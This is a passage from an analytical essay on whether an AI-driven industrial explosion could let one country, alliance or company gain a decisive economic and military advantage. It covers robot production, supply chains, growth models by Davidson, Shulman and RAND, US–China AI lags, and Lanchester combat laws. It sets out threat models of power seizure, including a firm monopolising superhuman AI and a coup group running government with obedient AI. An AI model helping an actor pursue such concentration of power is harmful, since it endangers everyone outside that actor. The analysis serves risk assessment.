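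Stockpiles don't help for long. If use doubles every year, a stock that would last ten years at today's rate runs out in three.

Advanced chips are probably the hardest input to make independently. TSMC's best production lines are in Taiwan, and they need lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML supplies. ASML buys parts from specialised firms in several countries. A faction without access to this supply chain would have to recreate it. Shulman replies that chip companies have expanded slowly by choice, because a new plant is a bad investment if demand disappoints, and because engineers take years to train. In 2023, TSMC expected AI chips to grow from 6 percent of its revenue to somewhere in the teens within five years. Shulman thought this too cautious, and the AI chip boom since then supports his view. With certain demand and unlimited AI engineers, chip production could surely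 grow faster than it has. It is unclear how much faster, since no company has tried to double its leading-edge plants every year.

Bearings and motors are simpler, and many countries make them, but a humanoid robot needs dozens, all made to very fine tolerances. The best small motors use magnets containing rare earths, and China refines around 90% of the world's supply. Motors can be designed without these magnets, but they are usually heavier for the same power.

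Mining may not expand fast enough to support very rapid economic growth. Davidson and Hadshar point out that shortages of raw materials have never capped growth, because people have found substitutes, used materials more efficiently and mined poorer ores. But past growth was slow enough to leave time for these changes. A new mine often takes more than a decade to go from discovery to production, and an economy that doubled every year would grow about 1,000 times larger in ten years.

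The same calculation applies to anything slow to build. The table gives rough present-day lead times and the growth of the whole system while each project is under way:

| Project | Lead time | Growth with one-year doublings | Growth with three-year doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar farm or ordinary factory | 1–2 years | 2–4 times | 1.3–1.6 times |
| Advanced chip plant | 2–4 years | 4–16 times | 1.6–2.5 times |
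| Nuclear power station | 5–10 years | 32–1,000 times | 3–10 times |
| Mine, from discovery | 10–20 years | 1,000–1,000,000 times | 10–100 times |

With three-year doublings, planners could order most of these things in advance, but one-year doublings would be too fast for opening mines in the usual way. Planners would have to start with known deposits, expand existing mines, recycle scrap and cut lead times drastically. This may be feasible, because much of the delay comes from exploration, finance and legal approval, all of which AI could speed up. Power supply is easier to expand than ore supply, since a faction can add solar panels a few at a time and use each one once it is connected, though it also needs batteries and transmission lines.

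Legal limits on building could hold back production even if robots were plentiful. In New York and San Francisco, such limits have pushed the price of homes to several times the cost of construction. Shulman accepts that they are costly but doubts that they would stop an industrial explosion everywhere. If the United States refused to allow the new factories, a country like the United Arab Emirates could accept them and perhaps multiply its income 100-fold. Countries that still refused would then lose income and risk falling behind militarily. He contrasts this with nuclear power, which many countries could restrict without becoming helpless against their rivals.

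This is a good reason to expect that some country would allow rapid construction, but a small one would lack the ore, chip plants and large workforce needed for the transition. It would have to import them from countries that might reasonably refuse to help build a future conqueror. The few countries large enough to make nearly everything they need at home also have many laws, landowners and voters that could slow construction.

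### The economists' objection

According to Shulman, most economists think AI is extremely unlikely to cause explosive growth, which researchers often define as 30 percent a year. At that rate, output doubles every 2.6 years. Some economists have told him that even a billion times as many scientists might raise growth only from 4 percent to 6 percent. Shulman rejects this view, but the main argument for it is serious.

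The argument relies on the Baumol effect. When one industry becomes much more productive, its goods get cheaper and it accounts for less of the economy. Farming once employed most people, but its productivity has risen so much that food is now a small part of spending in rich countries, and further gains in farming barely affect total growth. Health care and education, where productivity has risen slowly, have taken up a growing share. If AI improved half of the economy without limit and left the other half unchanged, the unchanged half would soon determine the growth rate. If the output of the two halves had to be used in fixed proportions, total output would only double, as in the first row of the table on human work.

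Shulman replies that many economists don't accept the premise they are asked to consider. Some object that a company would still need managers, marketers or entrepreneurs, but AI that could do everything people can do could do those jobs too. Others assume that AI will never have capable robot bodies. He also points to economists' own growth models, in which extra machines become less useful as they outnumber the workers who operate them. If machines can also be workers, investment adds workers as well as machines, so this decline no longer occurs.

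Shulman recommends *Explosive growth from AI automation*, a review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu that tests the objections numerically. He says they found it difficult to block explosive growth without assuming that people would place implausibly little value on having more of the goods AI can produce. He adds that the Baumol effect didn't prevent the Industrial Revolution from eventually making people far richer, even though farming had been most of the economy.

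Both sides may be right about different periods. If AI and robots can do everything, the Baumol objection mostly no longer applies, and the remaining constraints are physical limits and politics. If they can do only 80 or 90 percent of tasks, bottlenecks could hold total output to a modest multiple of its current level for years.

The economists' argument also applies better to GDP than to weapons. A country's output of drones could rise 100-fold while its GDP grew slowly, because people spent most of their money on human teachers, nurses and musicians, whose work robots had not made cheaper. Shulman's central case concerns energy, mining, computers, factories and military hardware, none of which requires robots that can do jobs like nursing. For conquest, the important value of *h* is the human share of work in those industries, which could be much lower than in the economy as a whole.

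### Robots in late 2026

The number of factory robots is growing far too slowly for an industrial explosion. IFR reports that the world's stock of industrial robots rose by 9 percent in 2025, a rate that doubles it about every eight years. Roughly three in ten of the new robots replaced old ones that went out of service. IFR expects yearly installations to rise from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029. Most industrial robots are arms that repeat a limited set of movements, such as welding or lifting, in places that engineers have arranged around them.

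Humanoid robots are much rarer, but sales are growing quickly. The market research firm Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (Eastmoney, 2026), a Chinese news report, puts the firm's count for the first nine months at over 38,000. Tesla has begun producing its Optimus robot in California, and Elon Musk says shipments to customers could be ready next year (Owens, 2026, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*).

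Few of these robots are used to make goods. By Counterpoint Research's count, 13 percent of shipments in the first half of the year went to manufacturing and 5 percent to warehouses and logistics, or about 4,000 robots in total. More than 60 percent went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data. IDC (2026), another market research firm, similarly found that over 85 percent of deployments were for performances, education, data collection and guided tours. TechNode (2026), however, reports that industrial and commercial uses made up over 70 percent of about 19,100 shipments in the same half-year. Much of the difference may be because "commercial" could include robots that greet customers in shops.

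Prices are already lower than Davidson and Hadshar assumed. Morgan Stanley forecasts Chinese shipments of 50,000 humanoid robots in 2026 (Liao, 2026, *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*). It estimates the market's value at $2 billion (Shanghai Stock Exchange, 2026), which implies an average price of about $40,000. For 2030, it forecasts 446,000 robots and a $15 billion market, or about $34,000 per robot.

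In the forecast, therefore, yearly sales rise ninefold while the price falls only 16 percent. At that rate, sales would have to double 12 or 13 times for the price to halve, compared with Davidson and Hadshar's range of one to five doublings. The comparison is loose, since buyers may move from small robots that dance to larger ones that carry loads. Still, it gives little support to the idea that mass production will quickly make robots much easier to build.

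A low price helps only if the robot works well. At $40,000, a robot that fully replaced one American manual worker would pay for itself in a year, and one that did the work of six would do so in two months. If it did only a quarter of one worker's job, payback would take four years, and the robot might wear out first. Manufacturers publicise shipments and successful trials much more readily than how long a robot runs between failures, how fast it works compared with a person, or how often someone has to step in. Without those numbers, it is unclear whether today's humanoids would earn back their price before wearing out.

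Robots in factories mostly do standardised jobs. Counterpoint Research lists moving materials, sorting and inspection, and describes groups of robots on production lines for electronics and car parts. People still do most of the work that requires a delicate touch or involves surprises, such as threading cables, fitting soft seals and finding out why a machine has jammed. They also install and repair the robots. These jobs are a large part of building a robot factory, so robots are still far from being able to produce more robots without people.

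Even if each robot did the work of six people, matching a workforce of 300 million would take 50 million robots. Reaching that number from 100,000 capable robots, which is more than now exist, would take nine doublings. If annual humanoid sales kept quadrupling, they would reach almost 13 million in 2030. IDC expects sales of about 510,000 that year, so it evidently doesn't expect robots to be building robots in large numbers by then.

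## Whether rivals would catch up

No country's robots can yet multiply without people, so nobody has the kind of head start that world conquest would require. If one country builds such robots *L* years before its rivals, and output on each side then doubles every *T* years, the leader will have completed *L*/*T* doublings by the time the rivals start. This head start multiplies the resource ratio R by 2^(*L*/*T*), and R stays at that level as long as both sides grow at the same pace.

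For a country with a quarter of world output, the 4.9 doublings to an R of 10 and the 8.2 to an R of 100 translate into these head starts:

| Doubling time | Head start for an R of 10 | Head start for an R of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 15 years | 25 years |
| 1 year | 4.9 years | 8.2 years |
| 3 months | 15 months | 25 months |
| 1 month | 5 months | 8 months |

The formula treats the rest of the world as a single rival, but some countries would start sooner than others, and one large rival that keeps up is enough to keep R low. The American economy is about 1.5 times the size of China's at market exchange rates. If both doubled every year and China started seven months late, the American lead over China would grow to 2.3 times. R could not exceed 2.3 even if China were the only rival.

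Rivals might also grow faster than the leader once they start, because copying is easier than inventing. If the leader doubled every year and the rivals doubled every eight months, the rivals would gain half a doubling a year and erase a lead of 4.9 doublings in about ten years. But if growth keeps accelerating, a fixed delay leaves rivals further behind. A one-year delay puts them one doubling behind when output doubles yearly, and twelve behind when it doubles monthly. Much of the disagreement about catching up is over whether the delay would shrink along with the doubling time.

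### Outgrowing the world

Tom Davidson's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) examines whether the country that leads in AI could come to dominate without a war, by growing until it produced more than 99 percent of the world's output. Davidson, who also co-wrote the one-year estimate for robot doubling times, describes the essay as speculative.

If every country grew at the same steady rate, the leader's relative advantage would stay the same, but Davidson expects growth to accelerate after AGI, which could widen the gap. Suppose a leader's output is 50 percent larger than a follower's. At today's growth rate of about 3 percent, the leader is 14 years ahead. If the follower retraces the leader's path 14 years behind, and output eventually doubles every two years, the leader will be seven doublings ahead, with 128 times the follower's output.

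Davidson illustrates this with hyperbolic growth, in which an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. Output at time *t* is *Y₀*/(1 − *kY₀t*), where *Y₀* is the starting output and *k* is a constant. If the leader and the rest of the world both follow this equation, the ratio between them has a simple form. Let *R₀* be the starting ratio and *g* the factor by which the leader's own output has grown since then:

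R = 1 + *g*(*R₀* − 1)

The lead grows without limit if *R₀* is even slightly above 1, while the rest of the world pulls away if it is below 1. In the equation, a country that starts with a quarter of world output has grown by only half when everyone else's output becomes infinite.

This is how Davidson answers the objection from trade. Countries that trade with one another grow as one large economy, so the United States, with 25 percent of world output, could not outgrow a trading bloc with the other 75 percent. A faction needs more than half of world output before acceleration works in its favour, and it matters a great deal how much more:

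| Starting share of world output | Further growth for an R of 10 | Further growth for an R of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 51 percent | 220-fold | 2,400-fold |
| 60 percent | 18-fold | 198-fold |
| 72 percent | 5.4-fold | 59-fold |

Davidson thinks a leader in AI could plausibly produce more than half of world output. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold, from 1 percent in 1500 to 8 percent in 1900. If American output rose eightfold while the rest of the world's output stayed the same, the American share would be 72 percent. The same increase would give China a two-thirds share.

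The British comparison supports this only weakly, because Britain still had an R of less than 0.1 after four centuries. The energy available to a single country may also be a problem. At today's energy efficiency, sunlight on American territory would allow about 130-fold growth. That is enough for an eightfold rise followed by a further 5.4-fold rise, or 43-fold growth in total, but not for the roughly 475-fold growth needed to reach an R of 100.

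An alliance would have an easier start. Davidson puts the combined share of the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia at just over half of world output, measured at market exchange rates. At purchasing power parity, the American share falls from 26 to 14 percent, which would bring the alliance down to about 40 percent even if its other members kept their shares. Since everything in the model depends on being above or below half, a share this close to half gives the alliance little assurance.

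### Suppliers, partners and space

No country makes everything it needs, so a leader that stopped trading would suffer too. Davidson accepts this but thinks the loss might be bearable. If a break in trade cut every country's output to a third, a country with more than half of the total would still have more than half. The leader could also withdraw gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get a trade deal that kept it ahead. And if its output was doubling every few months or weeks, growth would soon make up for a temporary loss.

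The weak point is the assumption that both sides lose the same proportion of their output. Suppose a country with 60 percent of world output falls to a third of its former level, while the rest of the world falls only to a half. The country then produces only as much as the rest of the world combined. A leader in AI that depended on foreign chipmaking machinery could easily lose a larger proportion than its rivals.

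Another objection is that a bloc that outgrows the rest of the world sets a precedent that endangers its own members. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of world output. Any 51 of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, but then 26 of the 51 could do the same to their partners, and the process could repeat. People who foresaw this might refuse to form the first bloc. Davidson replies that they might take the risk anyway, or use AI to make binding commitments. He is more convinced that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its economy from splitting off. An alliance of democracies shares an ideology but has no common government, so its members would have more reason to worry about a split than the provinces of one country.

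Growth on Earth would eventually slow, and followers could then catch up. A leader might prevent that by claiming resources in space, since less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. Forethought's essay leaves open whether a country with 60 percent of world output could take more than 60 percent of the resources there. If countries claimed space in proportion to their output, expansion would make an existing lead permanent without enlarging it, so a country with 90 percent of output would keep an R of 9. Expansion would raise R only if early arrivals could keep others out.

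### Whether a company could do it

Davidson thinks a single company is less likely than a country to outgrow the world, but finds the possibility surprisingly plausible. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, perhaps by automating its own research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI chips. It would then control nearly all high-quality cognitive work, but other people would still own the factories, machines and buildings.

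Davidson puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion, or four years of world output. No company could buy more than half of that, so it would have to build its own before a competitor caught up in AI. Davidson generously supposes that the company acquires $1 trillion of capital and then has nine months left. If the capital doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion. If it doubled once a year, which is his estimate for the period just after AGI, it would reach only $1.7 trillion.

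Even the $512 trillion would give the company an R of 1.3. At the same growth rate, it would need three more months to reach an R of 10 and a little over six to reach 100, provided the rest of the world added nothing meanwhile.

Davidson later revised this example. He now thinks the company should be judged by the AI it would have after a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI software without needing more chips. Such AI might design much faster machines, so he considers the company's chances better than he first did. In a later discussion, he still thought the company would probably fail, but suggested that the most plausible case for its success involved a six-month lead, $250 billion of capital and a doubling time that started at a month and kept falling. If the doubling time stayed at a month, $250 billion would grow to $16 trillion in six months, or 4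 percent of what everyone else owns, so the company would depend heavily on the doubling time falling.

Other companies could also demand a share of the gains. ASML, the only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines, could wait six months for the runner-up in AI to make a better offer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, replied that a company with superhuman AI could buy ASML, hire away its staff or pay its suppliers to build rival machines. Davidson thought going around ASML would still take many months, because its factories contain years of its suppliers' output. A company with a lead of only six months might not have enough time.

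### RAND's model of a widening lead

The most detailed model of catching up is in RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), which compares rival blocs. It gives the leading bloc an advantage in AI quality, use and hardware for 3 to 24 months, and then tracks what happens to the gaps between the blocs.

When there is plenty of hardware, two equations decide the outcome. Let *x* be the gap in AI quality and *z* the gap in use, both measured as logarithms:

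growth of *x* = λₓ*x* + β*z*

growth of *z* = ρ*x* + λ_z*z*

A gap in AI quality tends to widen by itself if λₓ is positive, which happens when better AI speeds up AI research by enough to outweigh copying. If λₓ is negative, the gap tends to close. The corresponding number for use, λ_z, is always negative in Sytsma's runs. β measures how much developers learn from seeing their AI in use, and ρ measures the extent to which better AI leads to wider use.

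The gaps close only if λₓ + λ_z < 0 and λₓλ_z > βρ. That is, the tendency of each gap to close must be strong enough to outweigh the gaps' widening effect on each other. Otherwise, a lead can widen even as the technology leaks to rivals, because wider use produces better AI, which brings still wider use.

Scarce hardware doesn't necessarily help the follower, because the leader can spend its extra income on chips and data centres, use them to run more AI, learn from that and earn more. The lead can widen when βμ > λₓ(λₕ + μ), where μ is the strength of the link from income to hardware and λₕ is the rate at which a hardware gap changes by itself.

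Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with different numbers and recorded how many runs ended with a 100-fold income gap within 20 years. The ranges in the table cover fast and slow investment:

| Length of head start | Runs that converged | Runs that reached a 100-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20–24% | 39–46% |
| 6 months | 20–22% | 45–53% |
| 12 months | 20–21% | 46–57% |
| 24 months | 20–22% | 58–62% |

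In the remaining runs, the gap was still widening after 20 years, but slowly. By then, the leader was only about 30 percent richer on average.

These percentages can't be read as probabilities because they depend on the ranges Sytsma chose. He drew each number from a wide range in which every value was equally likely, and for several of them there is no evidence about where the range should lie. The most important of these is λₓ, which he drew from between −0.30 and 0.50. Five eighths of that range is positive. Since λ_z is negative, any positive λₓ breaks the second condition, so most of the runs diverged because of the range he chose.

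The upper limit of 0.50 has a fairly fragile basis. Sytsma starts from estimates that AI software improves twofold every six months and that automated research could make this about four times as fast. He then assumes that half of software progress matters for the quality of a bloc's technology, and that a quarter of the speed-up remains as a lasting gap after rivals copy what they can. But the two sides of this debate disagree about how much would remain after copying.

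About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λₓ, meaning that AI progress was self-reinforcing, and 1,942 of those (78 percent) reached a 100-fold gap. Only 82 of the other 1,500 or so did, or about 5 percent. Runs with self-reinforcing progress therefore account for 96 percent of the 100-fold gaps. Someone who accepted Sytsma's other ranges but gave self-reinforcing progress a 10 percent chance would put the chance of a 100-fold gap at 13 percent, rather than around half.

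The model's equations describe income per person, so a 100-fold gap equals an R of 100 only if the blocs have equal populations. If the leader were a country with 4 percent of the world's people and the follower were everyone else, a 100-fold gap would be an R of about 4. Sytsma uses the 100-fold figure only to sort the runs, and says that 80 or 120 would have served as well. He also states that a decisive economic advantage does not imply the power to compel others by force. The model contains no weapons, third parties or alliances.

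The model's equations are also linear, so copying doesn't get easier as the gap grows. Sytsma notes that if it did, some of the runaway leads would level off at a very large but finite gap.

### Acting after the lead appears

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times richer. One policy, which he calls full-stack denial, restricts the leader's access to chips and supply chains in order to slow both its research and its construction of hardware. The other, ecosystem containment, keeps the leader's AI out of foreign markets through standards, certification and purchasing rules. The table gives the share of 100-fold gaps that each policy prevented:

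| Policy | With self-reinforcing AI progress | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

Strong denial worked better when the follower started earlier, preventing about a quarter of the 100-fold gaps in the self-reinforcing runs if it began while the gap was still small. In a shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives the median time to a 100-fold gap as about 10 years with self-reinforcing progress and 14.5 years without it, though the fastest runs took three years.

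The policies did poorly against self-reinforcing progress partly because of how he defined them. Strong denial lowers λₓ by 0.06, which can turn a value of 0.05 negative but barely affects a value of 0.3. A policy that did much more damage to the leader's research might work much better, but the model can't show whether one exists.

It is also unclear how a follower would deny resources to the leader. At present it is mainly the leader in AI, the United States, that restricts the other side's access to chips. A country with a fifth of the leader's income could do the same only if it controlled something the leader couldn't quickly replace, as China does with refined rare earths.

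### How fast rivals could copy

Forethought's essay treats copying as the most serious objection to the idea that one country could outgrow the world. Followers have often grown faster than leaders, as Japan and later China did in the twentieth century, because they could adopt technologies others had developed. AI developers also copy one another. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, it published a graph showing how performance improved as the model used more computing power to answer. Davidson thinks the graph alone made similar systems much easier to build. Customers who buy access to an AI can also train other models on its answers, a technique called distillation, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart to learn how it works.

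A government could try to stop its technology from spreading abroad, but its own companies would resist. A firm that sells advanced technology abroad keeps the revenue, while the buyer's whole country gains some of the knowledge. The sale makes both firms richer but reduces the leading country's future share of world output. To outgrow the rest of the world, the government would have to forbid many such sales and accept a lower income in the short run. It would also risk losing the customers to a foreign competitor.

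Davidson gives the example of American AI systems instructing German workers in how to build robots with existing German machines. Both sides would gain, since the Americans have cognitive labour to spare and the Germans have factories. But the robots would be in Germany, where they would build the next generation of robots and the German government could tax them. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so most of the new machines might be too.

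He concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to prevent copying. He thinks the most likely version of this effort is the United States and its allies extending their existing controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in a coup might also attempt it, because it could use obedient AI to run the government and block any sale it disliked.

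Kokotajlo disagrees about how much effort it would take. In his view, people leak, spy and take products apart at human speed, however fast the leader's AI is working. If the leader's technology advances 100 times as fast as technology does today, a six-month lead equals 50 years of progress at today's rate. A new machine that took engineers a year to understand would be long obsolete by the time they finished. Spying would also get harder, because AI systems would do the secret work and far fewer people would know anything worth stealing. He thinks even a small country with a six-month lead might outgrow everyone else if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

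Davidson replied that followers would have AI too. If AI speeds up designing a machine 100-fold, it should speed up copying one at least as much, since the copier has the finished product to work from. Kokotajlo accepted this for followers whose AI was about as good as the leader's, but he expected followers to be too far behind for that. Davidson granted that a six-month gap could be enormous in the middle of a software intelligence explosion, but he said the explosion must eventually run out. Followers would then get AI of nearly the same quality, perhaps with years of industrial growth still to come.

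They therefore disagree mainly about timing. If robots can double every month soon after the best AI appears, the leader could have most of the world's industry before anyone else has comparable AI. If factories take a year to double, a follower that is six months late in AI has missed only half a doubling.

In 2019, Kokotajlo argued that a lead of between four months and three years could be decisive if AI made progress 10 to 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, and that a project could keep such a lead by hoarding its discoveries. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA means decisive strategic advantage), he explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 100 ideas that its rivals lack. If the rivals gain 50 ideas a year, they are two years behind. If general progress speeds up and they gain 500 a year, they are only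 about ten weeks behind, even though they still lack the same 100 ideas.

He compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds after the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If a strong wind then pushes both cars equally, the gap in seconds shrinks. The wind stands for discoveries that everyone can use. If 90 percent of a leader's progress comes from these, faster progress will shorten the time by which it leads.

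The correction matters for the head-start formula because R does not change if the delay shrinks in proportion to the doubling time. Acceleration helps the leader only to the extent that the leader makes the progress itself and keeps it secret. Kokotajlo still thinks a single company that starts with 30 percent of the important research could probably gain a decisive advantage.

Today's AI companies do not seem to keep secrets well. Kokotajlo told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that security experts at the major companies believe the Chinese Communist Party has probably already penetrated them. This claim is second-hand and outsiders can't check it, but it suggests that keeping advanced AI from rivals would require much better security than the companies have now.

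### How far behind the followers are in 2026

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into an index of AI capability. By this measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months. The gap has ranged from 4 to 14 months.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are closer. Since January 2026 the best of them have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI, compared with three months in its October 2025 analysis. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July, ranked third on one independent index, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A follower with no AI industry of its own can therefore use AI that is only a few months behind, provided it has the chips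 to run it.

These lags aren't precise. The average gap between open and closed models was 8 points on the index, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year. Dividing the gap by that rate gives a lag of seven months, not four. Progress comes in jumps, so the estimate depends on whether one looks up when the frontier passed a given score or assumes a steady trend. The index also covers only models that Epoch AI can test, so a company that kept its best system to itself would look less advanced than it was.

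News reports often give the gap as a percentage of test scores, and those figures are smaller:

- Caixin Global (2026) reports a gap of 2.7 percent between the top American and Chinese models, from Stanford University's AI Index.
- *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives Bloomberg Intelligence's figure for June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year.
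- China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from a state-owned newspaper, puts it at around 3 percent in October.

Percentages like these can mislead, because scores bunch together when the best models get nearly everything right. They are a poor guide to how long a follower would need to catch up.

Analysts also disagree about the trend in China's lag behind the United States. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that the lag could reach nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, emphasises that China has dozens of strong developers while the United States has three leading ones. Both could be right, since the same chip shortage can hold back many developers at once.

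If the lag in AI became an equal lag in starting an industrial explosion, a country with a quarter of world output would end up with these values of R:

| Lag | Yearly doubling | Doubling every 3 months | Monthly doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 0.4 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 7 months | 0.5 | 1.7 | 43 |
| 14 months | 0.7 | 8 | about 5,500 |

If the leader's machines doubled every year, none of the lags measured since 2023 would be long enough for it to match the rest of the world's resources, but if they doubled every month, the average lag would give it an advantage well within the 10-to-100-fold range. Engineers today can't build anything close to machines that double every month, so the leader would have to invent them during its head start or extend its lead from months to years.

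A country can lead in AI and still trail in industry. China installs about nine times as many industrial robots a year as the United States. If the United States began expanding its robot output from those levels seven months before China did, its output would have to double about every two months to match China's by the time China started.

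## What superior numbers achieve in war

A country that extended its lead from months to years would still have to turn its factories' output into weapons and win battles with them. Military analysts often begin with two simple laws that relate numbers to losses. Nuclear weapons aside, the value of having ten times as many tanks, aircraft and drones as everyone else depends greatly on which law applies.

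### Lanchester's laws

Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer, worked out both laws during the First World War. The square law describes a battle in which every unit can see the enemy and shoot at it. Let *A* and *B* be the numbers of units on the two sides, and let *a* and *b* be the number of enemy units that each of them destroys in a given time. Each side's losses then depend on how many enemies are shooting:

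d*A*/d*t* = −*bB*

d*B*/d*t* = −*aA*

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that *aA*² − *bB*² stays constant throughout the battle. If it is positive at the start, only the second side's numbers can reach zero, so the first side wins. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, calls *aA*² a side's fighting strength. This strength is proportional to the quality of the side's units and to the square of their number.

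Suppose 1,000 units fight 100 of equal quality. When the smaller force has lost everything, the larger one still has √(1,000² − 100²), or about 995 units, a loss of 0.5 percent. For the smaller force to fight to a draw, each of its units would have to be 100 times as effective as an enemy unit. At odds of 100 to 1, each would have to be 10,000 times as effective.

Lanchester's linear law applies to hand-to-hand combat, where each soldier can fight only one opponent at a time. It also applies to guns that fire blindly into an area, because the same shelling hits more targets if more of them are there. Losses then depend on both sides' numbers:

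d*A*/d*t* = −*bAB*

d*B*/d*t* = −*aAB*

The constant quantity is now *aA* − *bB*, so numbers and quality count equally. The force of 1,000 loses 100 units, or 10 percent, while destroying the force of 100. The smaller force would need ten times the quality to draw, instead of 100 times.

### Terrain, dispersal and hiding

The square law suits open places such as the sky and the sea, where large forces can all fire at once. MacKay notes that Lanchester intended it for air combat. On land, many of the larger side's units may have nothing to shoot at.

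A narrow front reduces the advantage of superior numbers. If 1,000 units attack 100 of equal quality through a mountain pass that fits only 100 attackers at a time, and reserves replace each loss, the attackers lose 50 units instead of the five they would lose on open ground. To draw, the defenders need 19 times the attackers' quality in the pass, compared with 100 times on open ground.

A large army also loses much of its advantage if it arrives in separate groups. MacKay shows that splitting a force into *N* equal groups, which the enemy fights one after another, divides its fighting strength by *N*. In one of his examples, an army faces twice as many opponents, but each of its units is three times as effective. It loses if it fights them all together, but wins with nearly 60 percent of its units left if it can fight them one half at a time. However, a force of 1,000 would have to arrive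 in 100 separate groups of ten before 100 equally good units could hold it to a draw, and few generals would make that mistake.

Hiding is more useful to the weaker side. An army that cannot see its enemy has to fire at whole areas, and MacKay points out that its fire becomes less effective in proportion to the area the enemy is spread over. If both sides fire blindly, a side outnumbered ten to one can offset the disadvantage by spreading over ten times as much ground.

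In 1962 Seymour Deitchman, an American defence analyst, modelled a guerrilla war in which hidden guerrillas aim at soldiers they can see, while the soldiers fire into the area where they believe the guerrillas are. In this model, the number of soldiers needed to win rises with the square root of that area, so if the guerrillas spread over 100 times as much land, the army needs ten times as many soldiers. A tenfold advantage in numbers therefore helps a great deal, but an enemy with enough forest or city to hide in can cancel it.

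The square law can also fail when a few excellent units face many poor ones. The excellent units have so many targets that they destroy enemies as fast as they can find them, and the larger force can't use all its weapons at once. MacKay finds that the early stages of such a battle follow the linear law more closely, though the outnumbered side may still lose.

### How the laws fit real battles

The square law's best result comes from Iwo Jima, the Pacific island that American forces captured in 1945. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) cites a re-analysis by Stymfal in which the square law accounted for 99 percent of the variation in American troop strength over the battle. But the linear law accounted for 90 percent, and a logarithmic law, in which a side's losses depend on its own numbers, accounted for 94 percent. The daily records cover only the American side, and a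 good fit to one smoothly changing series is weak evidence for any particular law.

The laws did worse where historians have daily figures for both armies. Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, tested them on Kursk, the 1943 tank battle, and the Ardennes, Germany's last major offensive in the west. None of the three basic laws fitted well or consistently beat the others. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998), which uses data from the whole campaign, including air sorties, likewise rejects the linear and square laws. When Lucas and Dinges counted only the troops actually fighting at Kursk each day, the linear law explained 62 percent of the variation and the square law 29 percent.

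In the Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016), the military historian Christopher Lawrence lists nine tests of the equations on ground combat. None established the square law, and he concludes that the equations have failed. MacKay is more forgiving, because he thinks people could hardly keep accurate daily records in a battle chaotic enough to satisfy the law's assumptions, and the battles with good records tend to be collections of small separate fights.

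A more flexible formula replaces the square with an exponent that analysts estimate from data. MacKay reports one analysis of a range of battles, by Hartley, whose results imply an exponent of 0.7. Some analysts use 1.5 as a compromise between the two laws. The table gives the consequences:

| Exponent | Larger side's losses at 10 to 1, equal quality | Quality the smaller side needs for a draw at 10 to 1 | Quality needed at 100 to 1 |
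|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (square law) | 0.5% | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 1.5 | 2% | 32 times | 1,000 times |
| 1 (linear law) | 10% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.7 (Hartley) | 27% | 5 times | 25 times |

With equal quality, the larger side wins in every row. The laws differ on how heavy the winner's losses are and how much better the smaller side would have to be to win. Hartley's exponent may not be reliable at odds of 100 to 1, because large modern armies have rarely fought at odds close to that. MacKay adds that the best-fitting values vary so much from battle to battle that the formula is of little use for predicting the next one.

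### Biddle's case for skill

The equations may fit badly partly because they treat each unit's effectiveness as fixed. Stephen Biddle, a political scientist, argues in *Military Power* (2004) that how an army uses its forces matters more than how many it has or how advanced they are. He sorts earlier explanations of victory into theories about numbers, technology and the use of forces. The Dupuy Institute's *Are There Only Three Ways of Assessing Military Power?* (2016) questions this scheme.

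Biddle notes that firepower has been increasing since at least 1900. Troops in the open die, so a competent army has to limit its exposure. Since 1918, the best armies have done this with what he calls the modern system. Soldiers take cover, spread out and move in small groups while others fire to keep the enemy under cover. Commanders defend in depth, hold back reserves and concentrate forces only where they intend to attack. An army that does all this well suffers much less from better enemy weapons.

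He tests the theory on three battles that ought to favour explanations based on numbers or technology:

- **Operation Michael, 1918.** German troops broke through British trench lines in France after years of near-stalemate, though neither side had gained a great advantage in numbers or weapons.
- **Operation Goodwood, 1944.** British forces in Normandy attacked with several times as many tanks as the defenders, after a huge air bombardment, but German defences in depth stopped them.
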